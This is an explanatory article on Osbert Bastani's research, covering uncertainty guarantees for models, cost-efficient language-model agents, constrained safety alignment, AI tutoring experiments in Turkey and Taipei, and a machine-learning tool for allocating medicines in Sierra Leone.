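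This correction assumes that only the mix of patients has changed. If the same symptoms now point to a different disease, reweighting old cases cannot reveal it. The old data must also include some patients of every kind the new hospital sees, and the network's probabilities must be accurate, at least within known limits. The guarantee therefore depends on another network's estimates. The correction works well when the new hospital's patients are older than the last one's, but poorly when a new disease appears.

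The group also has methods for other kinds of change, such as when some diagnoses become more common. In 2022, Bastani, Aaron Roth and four colleagues presented a method for data that an adversary may choose one case at a time. It can also control the error rate within subsets of the data, such as pictures taken at night. However, it must be given the right answer after each prediction, which is practical for weather forecasts but much harder for diagnoses that nobody confirms.

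### Language model agents and alignment

Bastani's more recent work applies these ideas to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) combines a small, cheap model with GPT-4o. In each round, the small model reasons about a question and answers it. GPT-4o then reads the reasoning, judges the answer and corrects it if necessary. This costs little because providers charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes.

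A learned policy accepts one of the two answers or starts another round, with a limit of four rounds. When the policy is uncertain, it can take several of these options, and all the answers it accepts form a prediction set. Training adjusts both the policy and the threshold for including an option, so the system learns to keep costs down while meeting a reliability target.

With LLaMA-2-7B as the small model, answering 200 questions that require several facts cost 6.6 cents. The closest competitor with a guarantee cost 7.5 cents, and GPT-4o used alone over several rounds cost $8.27. The answer sets met the 90% target with an average of 2.35 answers each. However, a question also counts towards that target if neither model ever produced the right answer, so the share of sets that contain a right answer can be well below 90%.

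Other agents act by writing short programs that call tools or other models. *Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language that separates these calls from the program's own logic. The model writes a restricted form of Python, and a compiler translates it into this language with little change in accuracy.

The separation lets Quasar carry prediction sets through a program. If a condition might be either true or false, Quasar follows both branches and keeps all the results. Suppose a program must decide whether a picture contains an alcoholic drink, and the detector is unsure whether two of four objects are drinks at all. If one of the other two certainly contains alcohol, the answer is still a definite yes.

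The uncertainty often doesn't cancel out like this. On questions about everyday pictures, the sets missed the right answer 7.9% of the time, within the 10% target, but 58% of the tasks ended with more than one possible answer. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI assistants, the error rate averaged 8.6% but varied widely between random splits of the tasks, and 84% of the tasks ended in uncertainty. An assistant that has to stop and ask that often isn't very useful, even if its guarantee holds.

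Quasar's other features look more practical. It can collect requests for the user's permission and present them together, which reduced interruptions by 26% on both benchmarks and by 97% on 80 research tasks with many calls. It also ran those research tasks in 93% less time by making independent calls in parallel. Mell and colleagues counted the interruptions without observing any users, so they could not tell whether people check a long list of requests as carefully as individual requests.

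Bastani has also worked on alignment, which here means training a language model to be both helpful and safe. One approach is to maximise a score for helpfulness while keeping the average safety score above a limit. Developers usually alternate between adjusting the model and adjusting λ, the weight on safety, but this is expensive and often unstable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, found a way to choose λ before training the model. If training also penalises departures from the original model π₀, the ideal model for a given λ is

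π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) + λ g(x, y)) / β),

where r and g are the helpfulness and safety scores of answer y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers can therefore work out the best λ first and train the model once.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) places this method in a common framework with more recent ones that go back to alternating between the model and λ. One reason to alternate is that the formula describes an ideal model, which real training only approximates, so the finished model may not meet the safety limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) proves a bound on how far its own method can violate its limit. But a limit on an average still permits individual unsafe answers, and its usefulness depends on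 how well the safety score measures safety.

### Benchmark results without guarantees

Some of Bastani's work on language models reports only benchmark results. One example is Eureka, the 2024 system for writing robots' reward functions. Other work from that year reports a 5.65-fold average speedup with CodeLlama-13B, a model that is now several generations old. The training method may stay relevant longer than that result, because including the size of each speedup in the training examples worked better than removing examples with small speedups.

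A programmer can't tell from an average speedup how much faster the next program will be. This matters less than it would for an obstacle detector, because the programmer can time the new version and keep the old one if it is no faster. Eureka has a similar safeguard in its simulator. It is harder to check that a faster program still gives the same results, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

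## Field experiments with students and medicine supplies

Osbert Bastani, with Hamsa Bastani and others, has studied how people respond to a model's output. Even when the model is right, a student can copy its answer and learn nothing, and an official can ignore its forecast because it looks wrong.

### Advice in a virtual kitchen

In an early study, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri had online workers manage a virtual burger kitchen. Players gave chopping, cooking and plating jobs to staff with different skills and tried to finish four orders as fast as possible. In the harder version, the chef left after two rounds, leaving players with a sous-chef and a server who was slow at cooking.

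The researchers first recorded 172 people playing this version, then used an algorithm to find the one-line tip that would have helped them most. The algorithm weighed each action by its effect on the final result, much as VIPER does. The tip was "Server should cook twice". For the rounds without the chef, the researchers randomly gave 1,011 new players this tip, a tip chosen by the earlier players, a tip from a simpler algorithm, or no tip. In the last round, 19% of those with the main algorithm's tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in each other group. In an easier version with 1,317 players, the figures were 35% with the main algorithm's tip and 24–29% in the other groups.

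More people followed the tip from earlier players, which was to have the server cook once. That advice was wrong but less surprising. Many players ignored the better tip at first, but the share following it more than doubled over four rounds. The simpler algorithm's tip was part of perfect play, yet players did worse with it than with no tip, probably because it concerned a step that came too late to matter.

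Bastani and colleagues conclude that to benefit from a tip, people must understand it, believe that it will help, and have time to fit it into their own way of working. In the experiment, players who received the best tip also discovered parts of the game's best strategy that nobody had told them about. The researchers could calculate that strategy, which is rarely possible in a real workplace. The tip also left most of the work to the players, whereas a chatbot can do a student's entire exercise.

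### The Turkish school experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how having such a chatbot affects students. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Alp Sungu contributed equally to the study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Özge Kabakcı, a former chair of the maths department at the school where the study took place, led the writing of the exercises.

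In the autumn of 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school took part in the experiment. They came from about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11, and each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on their own, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

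The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions for the practice period, subject to timetable constraints. The control group had only textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4 with instructions to help with the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt. This prompt included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both supplied by teachers, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so the groups were comparable. The main analysis leaves out honours classes, which the school fills differently.

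The table gives average scores out of 100. For the two AI groups, it adds the estimated effect to the control group's average.

| Condition | Practice score | Compared with control | Exam score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | – | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +48% | 26.7 | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +127% | 31.7 | About level |

The 17% drop is a loss of 5.4 points out of 100. The standard error is 2.2 points, so the loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points, and its exact size is less certain than that there was harm. For GPT Tutor, the effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2. Laptops alone can't easily explain the loss, because the GPT Tutor group had them too.

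Students with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. Student surveys would therefore be a misleading way for a school to choose between these tools.

### Evidence that students used it as a crutch

The researchers' working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, compares two ways GPT Base could have harmed learning, by teaching students wrong methods or by letting them skip the work. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time, making reasoning errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

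The researchers found no clear sign that students had learned wrong methods from the chatbot, which would have led to especially low scores on exam problems similar to those on which its reasoning failed. Arithmetic errors and flawed reasoning in the chatbot's solutions lowered practice scores by similar amounts. This suggests that students were copying, because the researchers expected those who read the solutions to catch arithmetic errors more easily.

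The chat logs support this explanation. Students using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Those using GPT Tutor sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the tool. Over the four sessions, they increasingly asked for help or tried their own answers.

This makes copying the more likely explanation but does not prove it, since the researchers did not randomly assign who copied. The experiment also cannot show which part of GPT Tutor protected students, because the tutor had both the correct solutions and the instruction to withhold them. Testing a version with only one of these would help separate the effects.

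Bastani and colleagues conclude that people who deploy such tools need to design them to preserve learning. They reason that users have to check an unreliable system's answers and can't do so without the underlying skills. The experiment measured only the short-term part of this argument, because students took each exam right after practising. It also covered only one subject at one school, when chatbots were still new. A more accurate model than GPT-4 would give fewer wrong answers but also make copying more rewarding, so better accuracy alone might not prevent the loss of learning.

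Sungu told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, that he had not expected AI to harm learning. He also described GPT Tutor's prompt as fairly simple, so the tutor's failure to raise exam scores is weak evidence that a better one would fail too.

### Later studies of AI and learning

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial maths platform and also reports that students learned less, and spent less time on problems, after ChatGPT appeared. Because nobody assigned those students to use AI, the study compares problems that AI could easily solve with others, and supervised work with unsupervised work. The paper also describes three experiments in which people did better with AI help but later persisted less and performed worse without it.

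In another experiment, students learned more with an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a random half use AI. On a test without AI right afterwards, that half scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). A week later the gap was 0.21, though the evidence for it was weaker. The loss in Turkey was about 0.19 standard deviations.

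Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. The Turkish result therefore seems atypical. How students use AI may explain part of the difference. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things, and their gains lasted. The few who had it write their essays submitted better work at first but lost that advantage within a week. This fits the crutch explanation, but the students chose how to use AI, so those who asked for explanations may have differed in other ways.

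Building a tutor for a particular course does not reliably solve the problem. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Sections with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course, and their students participated much less in online activities. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate was less certain. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts a college study that found a similar effect with another study that hinted at benefits for struggling middle schoolers.

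Closer supervision has had better results. In the British trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which involved 165 students, a human tutor checked every message from the AI before a student saw it. Students who used the AI were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than those who had only a human tutor. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on a larger trial.

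The Bastanis' own follow-up study varied the exercises instead of the chatbot. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until they had made a serious effort. For a randomly selected half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each new problem, based partly on their chats and code edits. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

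Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the personalised sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but the personalised group spent more time on them and asked the chatbot better questions. The gain was 0.22 standard deviations for beginners and almost zero for students with some Python experience. The Hechinger Report points out that all the students had volunteered, so a compulsory class might respond differently. Both groups also had the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether students learn more with it than without it.

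### Medicine supplies in Sierra Leone

The Sierra Leone project tested a system that officials use to divide a limited national stock of medicine among more than 1,000 health facilities every three months. The country's government provides free care for pregnant women and young children, but some clinics run out of medicine while others have too much. Officials previously divided the stock using a spreadsheet based mainly on average demand over the last three months.

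Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani worked with the government to build a tool that forecasts demand and recommends how to distribute the stock. They published the study in *Nature* in April 2026 with Jatu Abdulai, Patrick Bayoh and Lawrence Sandi of the National Medical Supplies Agency and Francis Smart of the Ministry of Health and Sanitation.

Poor records made forecasting difficult. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that an average of 40% of each facility's records were missing or unreliable. The researchers therefore trained one model on all facilities and products together. If well-documented clinics need more of a medicine in a certain season, the model can apply that pattern to a clinic with few records.

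The clinics with the worst records are often the poorest, and their needs may follow a different pattern from those of richer clinics. To account for this, the researchers gave the model a starting estimate for each clinic based on how many women and children live within reach of it. They calculated that number from census data, travel times and satellite images. The fewer reliable records a clinic has, the more its forecast depends on the starting estimate.

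A less accurate forecast can lead to a better allocation. Suppose two clinics need 60 and 40 packs of a medicine, and officials share 100 packs in proportion to the forecasts. Forecasts of 90 and 60 are wrong by 50 packs in total, but their ratio is right, so the clinics receive 60 and 40. Forecasts of 50 and 50 are wrong by only 20 packs in total, but each clinic receives 50, which leaves the first 10 packs short and the second with 10 too many.

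Decision-aware learning trains the model with the allocation in mind. The actual system uses an optimisation procedure instead of proportional shares, and the 2022 version trains the forecasting model to minimise

Σₙ |wₙ| · |forecastₙ − demandₙ|,

where n runs over the facilities. The weight wₙ estimates how much a small change in a facility's forecast would alter the total unmet demand, through its effect on the allocation. A clinic with a full storeroom will get no new stock whatever its forecast, so its weight is close to zero and the model can concentrate on the others. The researchers calculate the weights once and then retrain an ordinary forecasting model with them. Earlier methods either had to solve the allocation problem again at every training step or needed a specially built model, and none could handle the data from 1,040 facilities.

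On one month of past data for eight medicines, the method left an average of 1.3% of demand unmet, compared with 15% for the spreadsheet. Chung and colleagues calculated these figures from recorded demand, without anyone using the recommendations, so the figures are weak evidence of how much the tool would help in practice.

### What the 19% measures

The government introduced the tool in stages, starting with five of the country's 16 districts, which let the researchers compare the pilot districts with those still waiting. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the waiting districts so that their combined trend before the rollout matches that of the pilot districts. Any difference in growth afterwards is the estimated effect. With invented numbers, if consumption rose by 25% in the pilot districts and by 6% in the weighted comparison, the estimated effect would be 19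 percentage points.

Consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19%, according to the study's abstract in *Data from: Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (2026). Penn Today reports a 32% rise at facilities serving poorer and more remote populations. Neither source gives a margin of error. With only five pilot districts, an outbreak or a delivery problem in one could noticeably change the result, and Sierra Leone has faced disruptions including an attempted coup and a widespread power cut. Weighting the comparison districts helps only if they and the pilot districts would have continued on the same trend without the tool.

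Consumption is also only a proxy for access. It rises when a clinic can treat patients it would previously have turned away, but it may also rise because staff with full shelves hand out medicine more freely. Better access also doesn't show how many patients recovered or how many mothers survived. Measuring that would take records of illness and deaths, and probably a longer comparison, which is harder now that the government has extended the tool to the whole country and no districts remain without it.

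Officials have the final say and can override the tool's recommendations, so the 19% is the combined effect of the software, their judgement and the training they received. Chung spent weeks running that training and led the design of an interface that resembled the old spreadsheet. Some officials had feared that the tool would replace them or that they would be blamed if it went wrong.

The research team's account, *Behind the Paper*, argues that such a system should support human judgement instead of replacing it, and describes how local knowledge changed the project. At first, the researchers wondered whether to prioritise rural clinics or keep larger facilities from running out of supplies. On field visits, they found that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, so patients travelled to the larger facilities when they urgently needed care. The researchers would not have learned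 this from the consumption records alone.
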